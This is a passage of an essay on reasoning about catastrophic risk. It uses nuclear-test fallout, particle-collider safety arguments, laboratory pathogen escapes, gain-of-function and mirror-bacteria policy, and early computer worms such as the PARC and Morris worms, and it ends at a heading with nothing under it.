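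Kunkle and Ristvet say that about 665 islanders received too much radiation. The authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen, but the people of Rongelap and Utirik had to wait two days. The fallout also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the official danger area and had no warning of the test. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, about 75 times the limit for the American atomic agency's staff. One of them, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have aggravated.

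The people of Rongelap went home in 1957 but left again in 1985, after reports that the atoll was still contaminated. The National Security Archive also cites a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout from American tests might account for 55% of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

Bravo's failure escaped the test site, but the fallout could not multiply, and the planners survived to learn from it. Within a week they had traced the fallout to the top of the cloud. After a later test in the series, scientists sampled seawater over a large area to map where the debris had landed, and the United States made the danger area ten times larger. If Trinity had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct the ignition calculation.

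### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues use Bravo to show that experts can make a serious error in a physics calculation even when they know the stakes are high. A safety report, they point out, gives the chance of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. The full probability is

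$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. It looks solid, and reviewers think there is only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, they still think a catastrophe unlikely, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

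$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 0.000001$$

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the calculation would hardly lower it. Even if the report's figure were one in a trillion, the risk would still be about one in a million.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading journals do. Physics may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it:

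| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk in this example |
|---|---|
| Certain | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |

The top row corresponds to Littlewood and Strigini's cautious rule for software.

The two weapons tests belong at different ends of this table. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had been wrong about how fast hot air loses energy, the bomb would still have been far too weak to heat enough air. The fallout prediction had no such backup. Once the planners were wrong about the top of the cloud, the safety of people on the atolls depended on luck with the wind.

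One objection to this reasoning is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, so by this reasoning it seems we shouldn't do anything. They answer that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil looks just as dangerous, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million.

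### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" (a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself), or a change in the vacuum of space that would spread outwards at the speed of light. Like atmospheric ignition, any of these would kill everyone on Earth.

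The main reassurance comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions were dangerous, the Moon should not still be there. This argument resembles Bethe's argument from the stars, and it is attractive because it doesn't require knowing exactly what happens in a collision.

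The cosmic-ray argument requires natural collisions to be like artificial ones, but they differ in one respect. Whatever a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon keeps moving fast and may pass straight through, while two collider beams meeting head-on may create something slow enough to stay. A safety study for RHIC therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down and end up in newly forming stars, which would then explode. The study used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk at less than two in a billion per year of operation.

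That argument had about thirty steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk. The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of how often planets are destroyed. They corrected for this with a model of when planets form, and calculated that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. By then, RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument. The gap turned out to be harmless, which suggests that a flawed safety argument need not mean much danger, though one case is too few to estimate how often that is true.

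For the LHC, Ord and colleagues asked how small the chances would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of destroying it must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming such a low figure without a separate argument was overconfident, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

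Physicists might fairly answer that a flaw in a proof of safety does not create a danger. To destroy the Earth, the LHC would still have to make a black hole that lasted and grew quickly, and very little in physics suggests that it would. But that argument is about the second term of the formula, and it needs its own evidence, which a very small number for the first term does not provide. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who analysed the black-hole risk, has spoken of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A figure that small can only be the risk assuming the physics is right, because nobody can be that sure of the physics itself.

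Mangano and Steven Giddings had a better answer in their written analysis, which Ord and colleagues praise. They give three arguments, each needed only if the ones before it fail. First, several theories predict that tiny black holes evaporate at once. Second, if they don't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. Third, if they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, they would either consume the Earth so slowly that it would end from other causes first, or grow fast enough to have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

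If each argument had a one in a hundred chance of failing, and they failed independently, all three would fail together one time in a million. But their independence is doubtful, as it was for the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs. The first two arguments both rely on current theories of how black holes behave, so an error in those theories could undermine both. The third relies much more on observations of old stars, so it adds more protection than another theoretical argument would.

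Evidence from nature can still mislead if the natural event is a poor match for the test. The planners of Castle Bravo also had a natural precedent, the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. It threw fine dust into the stratosphere, where the dust stayed long enough to spread around the world. The coral thrown up from Bikini was much coarser and fell the same day.

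## Pathogen research and laboratory escapes

The fallout from Castle Bravo travelled more than a hundred miles, but it weakened as the debris spread out and its radioactivity decayed. A virus need not weaken as it spreads, because each patient produces more of it. Distance also offers little protection against a virus. The operators at Los Alamos were safe a quarter of a mile from a burst, but the first patient in Beijing's 2004 SARS outbreak took a train home while she was ill.

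### Biosafety levels

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. The level depends on how ill the microbe can make people, how it spreads, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Some AI companies have imitated this scheme.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of bacteria | Open benches, handwashing |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; a ventilated safety cabinet for work that could throw droplets into the air |
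| 3 | Tuberculosis, SARS | All open work inside cabinets; two sets of doors; air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola | Sealed cabinets or suits with their own air supply; filtered exhaust air; treated waste |

The cabinet, gloves and mask form the primary barrier between the microbe and the worker, and the building, with its doors, filters and drains, forms the secondary barrier between the laboratory and everyone else. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, call an escape internal if it passes only the primary barrier and external if it passes both. An infected worker can carry a microbe through the secondary barrier by going home. After that, containment depends on the worker reporting a fever, doctors considering the right disease, and health officials finding the worker's contacts.

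*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that there were 38 level 4 laboratories in the world in 2010 and 2011, compared with several thousand at level 3. A laboratory's level describes its equipment and rules, but indicates little about how well the staff follow those rules. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of the infections they found to procedural errors.

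### The chance that one escape becomes an outbreak

Whether an escaped virus causes an outbreak depends heavily on luck with the first few patients. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average ($R = 3$), roughly the figure for SARS before hospitals took precautions. At each step in a simple model, an infectious person either infects somebody, with probability $3/4$, or stops being infectious, with probability $1/4$. These three-to-one odds produce an average of three infections per person.

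Let $q$ be the chance that the chain of infections started by one person dies out. If the person stops being infectious first, the chain is over. If they infect somebody first, there are two infectious people, and both of their chains have to die out, which has probability $q^2$. So

$$q = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}q^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

(The equation has another solution, $q = 1$, but that is the right one only when $R$ is 1 or less.) The same steps give $q = 1/R$ for any $R$ above 1. If there are $n$ independent escapes, all of them die out with probability $(1/R)^n$, and the chance of a major outbreak is

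$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{R}\right)^n$$

With $R = 3$, the probability is 67% for one escape and 89% for two. The same arithmetic applies to anything that copies itself, including software.

In this model the number of people each patient infects follows a geometric distribution, in which a quarter of patients infect nobody. SARS was much more uneven. James Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the Effect of Individual Variation on Disease Emergence*, described the unevenness with a number $k$, which is smaller when fewer people do most of the infecting. The geometric model corresponds to $k = 1$, and their estimate for SARS was 0.16. The chance of dying out then solves

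$$q = \left(1 + \frac{R(1-q)}{k}\right)^{-k}$$

With $R = 3$ and $k = 0.16$, $q$ is about 0.76. About 62% of patients infect nobody, and a few infect a great many people.

| Independent escapes | Chance of a major outbreak, $k = 1$ | Chance of a major outbreak, $k = 0.16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% |
| 2 | 89% | 42% |
| 3 | 96% | 56% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 74% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 93% |

The value of $k$ is uncertain. *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology* gives a median of 0.06 for SARS, which would cut the chance for a single escape to about 10%, but its method tends to produce lower values than other studies do.

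Uneven spreading makes a single escape less dangerous, but it also makes an escape that dies out weaker evidence of safety. At $k = 0.16$, three escapes in a row would all die out 44% of the time, and a laboratory with that record could easily believe it was safe anyway, as the Nimrod's operators did. Each case still infects three people on average, so an outbreak that gets going triples with each round of infection until people bring $R$ below 1 by isolating the sick and tracing their contacts.

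### Six SARS infections in eight months

The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003. Between August 2003 and April 2004, six people caught the virus in three institutes that held it for research. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account.

A graduate student in Singapore was working with West Nile virus in a level 3 laboratory and had no reason to expect SARS, but his sample also contained SARS virus. He handled it on 23 August and fell ill three days later, according to *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection* from the CDC, the US public health agency. Doctors diagnosed SARS after he went to hospital. Health officials traced 84 contacts and quarantined 25 of them at home, and none of them caught it. Investigators found that the laboratory had poor records and defective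 equipment, and that the student had too little training for level 3 work.

The Taipei laboratory worked at level 4. In December 2003 a military scientist there found a leaking bag of waste and, because he was about to travel, cleaned it up in a hurry without proper protection. He then flew to Singapore for a conference. When he became ill, he tested positive for SARS. WHO inspectors found that staff worked shifts of 12 to 14 hours and had no procedure for reporting accidents. The authorities quarantined his contacts, 74 by WHO's count and 95 by earlier reports, and again nobody else was infected.

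In Beijing the virus did spread. Doctors had treated the first patient for pneumonia, and the outbreak was discovered only through a nurse who had caught SARS from her. The nurse infected five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people, and CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) says no new cases were reported after 29 April. Neither of the two researchers who fell ill that spring is known to have experimented with live SARS virus, according to UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says*. A health check limited to people working with SARS would have missed both researchers and the student in Singapore.

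There had also been a warning in February, when two other students in the same department were hospitalized with what turned out to be SARS. One had apparently failed to inactivate a sample properly and contaminated a microscope room, where the other caught the virus. Both recovered and infected nobody. Antibody tests officially identified their infections only in May, although Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute had known earlier. Including these two students, there were eleven cases, four of them infected at the institute, and one death. The Chinese authorities stopped the spring outbreak in about a month, but people had been catching the virus through the institute's faulty procedures since at least February.

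Of the six people infected in laboratories, only one passed the virus on. If patients spread SARS as evenly as the geometric model assumes, with $R = 3$, the chance that at least five of the six would infect nobody is about 0.5%. With Lloyd-Smith's $k$, it is about 27%. Isolation also helped limit spread, so these six cases can't determine $k$, but the lack of onward infections in Singapore and Taipei is not much evidence that either laboratory's escape was minor.

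### Smallpox, foot-and-mouth disease and influenza

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker fell ill with the disease in Birmingham, England. Parker, a photographer at the university's medical school, worked one floor above a laboratory that kept the virus. Doctors took about thirteen days to recognise smallpox, which few of them expected to see again. Health officials then isolated her closest contacts and gave hundreds of people a vaccine that works even a few days after exposure. Her mother caught smallpox and survived, but Parker died that September. Official investigators thought the virus had travelled through air ducts, but a court did not accept this, and the route is still unknown. Another photographer at the school had caught a milder form of smallpox in 1966, and investigators at the time did not trace that outbreak to the laboratory.

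The 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Surrey was easier to trace. The disease affects cattle, pigs and sheep, and Britain had been free of it for six years when it appeared on a farm on 3 August. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer at nearby Pirbright both used it. Contaminated waste had leaked from a damaged pipe, and construction vehicles had carried contaminated mud to farms. People on the site had long known about the damaged pipework. Genetic analysis dated the escape to between 13 and 26 July, so it went unnoticed for one to three weeks.

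Officials restricted livestock movement and slaughtered animals around the infected farms. They declared the outbreak over too soon because they had missed an infected farm that linked the first cluster to a later one. The disease returned in mid-September, outside the 10 km zone they had been watching. They culled 1,578 animals in total, and the losses came to about £200 million. Officials could at least order every animal near a farm killed, which is not an option when a disease spreads among people.

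An H1N1 influenza strain that appeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 spread around the world. It caused mostly mild illness in people under 21, who were born too late to have been exposed to related strains. Its genes closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950, as if it had been kept frozen since then. Dhawan and colleagues think an influenza vaccine project was the likely source. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an accident, Western scientists kept quiet to preserve cooperation during the Cold War, and most researchers accepted a laboratory origin only around 2009. No one has identified the laboratory, so even then no one could correct its procedures.

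An escaped pathogen can also infect thousands of people without spreading from person to person. In the summer of 2019, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released waste gas containing *Brucella* bacteria, which cause a long fever. Officials found the first infections in November, and a year later the count had reached 10,528. People rarely pass brucellosis to one another, so the size of the outbreak depended mainly on how much the plant released and who was downwind, as did the harm from Bravo's fallout.

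### What the published record leaves out

Blacksell and colleagues searched for all published reports of laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, 12 of which got past the secondary barrier. More than a third of the infections (109) came from one *Salmonella* outbreak in American laboratories. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences between laboratories.

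Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*. The true number of accidents could therefore be much higher than the number reported, and Blacksell and colleagues say that their own count may be only a small part of the total. Even well-known cases are missing from their list of laboratory infections, which has two SARS cases from China, whereas Dhawan and colleagues count four infected workers at the Beijing institute. Two researchers who surveyed about 5,000 laboratories in 1951, instead of waiting for reports, learned of 1,342 infections and 39 deaths.

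The gaps also distort how dangerous an escape looks. Dhawan and colleagues list 70 known leaks since 1901, and 56 of them (80%) infected people in the community. But a leak that infects nobody is rarely published. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens have to report every release, and between 2004 and 2010 they reported 639. Eleven involved infections, and none of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. Many of these releases were small accidents inside the building, so the two lists count slightly different things. Still, 80% is far too high an estimate of the risk from a typical accident, and eleven infections are too few to show that laboratory infections do not spread.

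A newer review by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, found 712 infections in 250 reports from 2000 to 2024. That is more than twice the earlier total, though the period is only three years longer. Most of the difference probably comes from how the reviewers searched and what they counted.

### Making pathogens easier to transmit

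In 2011, two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of H5N1 bird influenza that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The groups wanted to know whether it could cause a pandemic and which mutations to watch for. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability. Much of it is harmless, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous microbe spread more easily or do more harm. In these experiments, researchers have to create at least part of the hazard to study it.

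Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, tried to put a number on the risk. From American reports they estimated a 0.2% chance per year that somebody in a level 3 laboratory would catch the virus under study. They took the chance that one infection would start a pandemic to be between 5% and 60%, a range that contains the 24% in the table above. Multiplying the two gives

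$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \qquad 0.002 \times 0.6 = 0.0012$$

or roughly one pandemic in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Because such a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people or many more, they put the expected toll at between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work.

Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these averages did not describe his laboratory. It had precautions well beyond ordinary biosafety level 3, a small and highly trained staff, vaccination, antiviral drugs, and a plan to quarantine anyone exposed. He multiplied the effects of these safeguards and concluded that the work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

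The two sides' estimates differed by a factor of at least three million, mostly because they disagreed about which evidence was relevant. Fouchier was right that a purpose-built laboratory should do better than the average. But multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards gives a risk as low as he calculated only if the safeguards fail independently, and people under pressure can cause more than one to fail at once. In Taipei, the same hurry led the scientist to skip his protective equipment, clean up badly and board an aircraft. The argument by Ord and colleagues about colliders also applies here. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning has a serious flaw, and that the right figure would then be Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest, one in 10,000 a year. The combined risk is then about one in ten million a year, which is about 3,000 times Fouchier's estimate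 but still a thousandth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest.

Even if people agreed on the risk, they would still have to judge how much the experiments are worth. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) starts from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War, which allow risk to human life only if safer means cannot provide the same benefit. By this standard, supporters have to show how much the research adds to what safer studies would teach, as *Gain-of-Function Research* explains. Their best reply is that safer studies cannot answer some questions, because no one can tell from a harmless strain whether a dangerous one could gain the ability to spread. That may be true of some experiments, but supporters have to make the case for each one separately.

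### American policy from 2012 to 2026

In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists agreed to pause this kind of H5N1 work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and similar viruses. It lifted that pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The government issued a broader policy in 2024, and in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the research again while officials wrote new rules.

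United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could also have serious consequences for society. The outcomes are:

- making a microbe more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
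- making it more stable or more transmissible
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated one

Research that only might produce these results can go ahead if a single independent federal body finds that it does not meet the definition. If a project unexpectedly meets the definition, the researchers must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, or they risk losing federal funds for up to five years.

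The policy set deadlines of 18 October for creating the review body, 17 November for guidance to universities and 16 January 2027 for universities to set up their own review panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists. Privately funded work is mostly outside the ban, although institutions that take federal money have to report it. According to the policy, stopping it everywhere would need a new law.

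Scientists on both sides of the older dispute have criticized the new policy. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, says the policy is worded so unclearly that it could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will frighten researchers away from studying infectious diseases altogether. About half of the 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should pay for safer facilities and better training rather than forbid research that helps prevent disease.

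Much of this trouble comes from having to classify an experiment before anyone knows its result. Earlier rules relied partly on lists of microbes, which are easy to apply but miss anything new. Under the 2026 policy, scientists judge the likely outcome instead. This approach covers surprises better, but two competent reviewers may disagree about what counts as a substantial risk.

### Asilomar: permission with conditions

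Biologists had faced a similar choice in the 1970s, before any accident had happened, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which can cause tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got into somebody. In 1974 Berg and ten others called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do.

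They agreed that most of the work could continue, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, but that a few kinds, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, should wait. They also asked for a biological barrier in addition to cabinets and doors. Researchers would use host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so any that a worker carried home would die.

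Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, set out to make a strain of bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. He removed the bacteria's ability to produce an essential part of the cell wall, but found that under some conditions they survived by coating themselves in slime, so he removed their ability to make slime as well. American rules in 1976 required that no more than one in 100 million cells of such a strain, or the DNA added to them, survive in natural conditions. Laboratories could check this with harmless bacteria, so biologists could improve the containment by trial and error before they relied on it for anything dangerous.

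Scientists could also test the original fear. In 1979 Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues reported an experiment under maximum containment in which bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse tumour virus proved far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. Officials relaxed most of the rules over the next few years. Scientists had no such evidence in 1975, and the restrictions delayed only some experiments by a few years, though the episode is often described as a case of scientists worrying too much.

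### Mirror bacteria: a proposal not to build

In December 2024, 38 scientists decided against this approach for another kind of organism, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body's enzymes don't easily break them down.

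The same property would make a living mirror bacterium dangerous. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Kate Adamala and colleagues (2024) argued that immune systems rely largely on the shape of bacteria's molecules to recognise and destroy them, and so might fail against a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill bacteria could not reproduce in it. It might therefore infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water where nobody could remove it. They thought such an organism was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody build one unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. Several of them had previously been interested in making mirror cells themselves.

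Adamala and colleagues argued that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to survive, even though most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness. Some nutrients have no handedness, ordinary bacteria can live on them, and a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium would need little else. They also considered weakened strains of the kind recommended at Asilomar. Those might protect against a simple leak, but somebody could later remove the safeguard, and the first success would show others how to make a hardier version.

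The argument against making mirror bacteria still rests on inferring the danger of the whole organism from evidence about its parts, because nobody can observe a mirror infection without making the organism. Researchers can safely test some steps of the argument, for example by checking whether immune cells respond to mirror proteins, and unexpected results could weaken it. But they cannot repeat the step that settled the matter after Asilomar, when Martin and Rowe tested the feared combination itself in a small and reversible form. If the warning is right, the first escape of a robust mirror bacterium could be permanent. Not building mirror bacteria also sacrifices less than a ban on recombinant DNA would have in 1975, since chemists can make mirror molecules without a living cell, although a mirror bacterium might make them more cheaply.

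The warning has had some effect. John Glass, a synthetic biologist at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes him but adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might expect. In June 2026, scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). A month later, the American policy classified the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which made it ineligible for federal funding. By September, no government had passed a law against it, Huxiu reported, and scientists disagreed about a ban. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror life, which would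 help people notice an escape sooner but not stop it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about where research toward mirror cells should stop. A mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins would help chemists produce longer mirror molecules for medicine, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make.

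## Experiments with self-spreading software

A mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away, but a programmer can write self-copying software in a day. Worms spread from computer to computer by themselves, while viruses insert themselves into other programs and spread when people run those programs. Researchers were experimenting with harmless versions by the early 1980s.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

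Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) had more than 100 computers on a local network, many of which only tested their own memory at night. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a worm, a program that ran on several of these idle machines at once. If one stopped running it, the others found another idle machine and copied the program to it.

They had built the worm so that it could enter only computers that reported being idle and accepted a request to restart. It also contained no code for writing to disks, so it could not damage anyone's files. Like the weakened bacteria that biologists wanted after Asilomar, it lacked an ability needed to do serious harm.

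One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning, dozens of computers had crashed, and when somebody restarted one, the worm crashed it again. The researchers guessed that a corrupted copy was crashing each machine it entered, then moving on to another because the worm was still one machine short. They could not tell which computers were still running the worm, and some computers were in locked rooms. But they had vaguely worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a network message that told every copy to quit. The message stopped the worm, but people had to restart 100 crashed machines around the building by hand.

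The failure spread far beyond the few machines the researchers had planned to use, but it did little harm because one message could stop every copy. They were also somewhat lucky, because the code that responded to the message was part of the same program that had probably become corrupted, and different damage might have disabled it.

Shoch and Hupp later identified other ways a worm could grow. For example, if a worm occupied two computers and somebody disconnected the cable between them, each half would treat the other as failed and start a replacement on another computer. When the cable was reconnected, there would be two worms on four computers. Shoch and Hupp added more checks and a separate "worm watcher" program that could shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. After the initial test period the worms ran without trouble, one for over a month, although the researchers still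 did not fully understand the unstable growth.

### Cohen's viruses

In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) tested how quickly a virus could take over a shared computer. In November 1983 he wrote one in eight hours, got permission to test it, and hid it in a new program that he offered to other users. The virus did no damage and left traces so that he could track it. Cohen carried out every infection by hand, so the virus could not spread without him. Even users who knew about the experiment ran infected programs. In all five trials he gained full control of the system in under an hour, with an average of under 30 minutes and a fastest time of under five.

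The administrators then banned all further security experiments on the system, including a planned change that would have helped them track viruses. Cohen negotiated for months to run trials on other systems, but the administrators refused, and their security officer would not read his proposals. Cohen attributed the refusals to fear, and argued that a ban stops only the people who ask for permission. This account gives only his side. Some caution was reasonable, since the first administrators had just learned that a user could take over their computer in five minutes. Others also refused to let him study edited activity logs, which is harder to explain because nothing could escape from the logs.

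In July 1984 Fred Cohen got two weeks on a computer set aside for virus experiments. It followed the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal set of rules for keeping secret information from people without clearance. His virus moved from a lower security level to a higher one without exploiting any bug, because the rules restrict secrets moving down but do not stop programs moving up. A system could therefore follow the model and still let a virus spread.

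A month later Cohen found a way to study spreading without releasing a virus. He recorded how users shared programs and calculated how far a virus would spread from each kind of account. On one system, a virus starting from a system account would reach an average of 160 users, within about a minute of their logging in. From an ordinary account it would reach 24 users and take ten hours. Most of the sharing involved a few accounts, much as a few patients caused most SARS infections, so protecting those accounts would slow a virus greatly. Cohen's measurements, like the readings physicists took below criticality, came from a system in a harmless state. They probably understated the danger because the records missed some of the sharing.

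### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet. At the time, the Internet linked about 60,000 computers, mostly used by researchers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was. Nobody had agreed to take part, and he released the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from.

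Morris meant the worm to spread widely while using so little computing time that nobody would notice. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. He worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. Restarting a computer killed the copies on it, and people typically restarted their machines every week or two, so he expected the number of copies to stay low.

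A simple calculation shows how delicate this plan was. Suppose every computer the worm can enter already has a copy, and each copy tries $n$ computers before somebody restarts its own. One attempt in seven produces a new copy, so the average number of new copies per old one is

$$R = \frac{n}{7}$$

This works like $R$ in an epidemic. If $n$ is below seven, the extra copies die out, but if $n$ is 70, each copy leaves ten more, all competing for the same computers. A program can easily try more than seven computers in a week. The court says Morris underestimated how often the worm would check a computer that already had it. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an analysis by two members of the MIT team that took the worm apart, also found that the check often failed. Extra copies made computers slower and busier, which made the check more likely to fail.

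Mail records at Cornell suggest that Morris had spent about ten days testing one of the worm's ways of breaking in. Those tests could show whether a copy would get into a computer, but not what would happen when thousands of copies kept trying to break into each other's machines. A trial on a few dozen isolated computers might have shown this.

The first reports came at about nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm was in thousands of computers. Morris saw what was happening and contacted a friend at Harvard, and at 3:34 a.m. an anonymous message went out explaining how to stop the worm. It took about two days to reach one of the main groups at MIT. Many sites had shut down their email because the worm was spreading through it, but this cut them off from advice and left them exposed to the worm's other ways in. As with the Viking lander's antenna, the failure had damaged the channel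 that people needed to correct it. Morris could not stop the worm himself, as Shoch and Hupp could stop theirs with one message, because he had deliberately made it hard to kill.

Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a first repair before six that morning. Five hours later they published a better one, because the first had a weakness. Most sites were free of the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release. The US Congress's auditing agency found that the worm had done no lasting damage, though experts said a few changes would have let it erase files (GAO, 1989). The MIT and Berkeley teams kept their reconstruction of the code private because they feared that somebody would release a destructive version before enough sites had fixed the flaws.

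Press reports put the number of infected computers at about 6,000. This figure reportedly came from an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of MIT's machines, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet:

$$0.10 \times 60{,}000 = 6{,}000$$

The worm could run on only two families of computer, which made up a different share of the machines at other sites than at MIT. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers was a more accurate estimate. He put the total cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, a range that was wide mainly because little was known and no organisation was responsible for keeping count.

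### Running malicious software without letting it out

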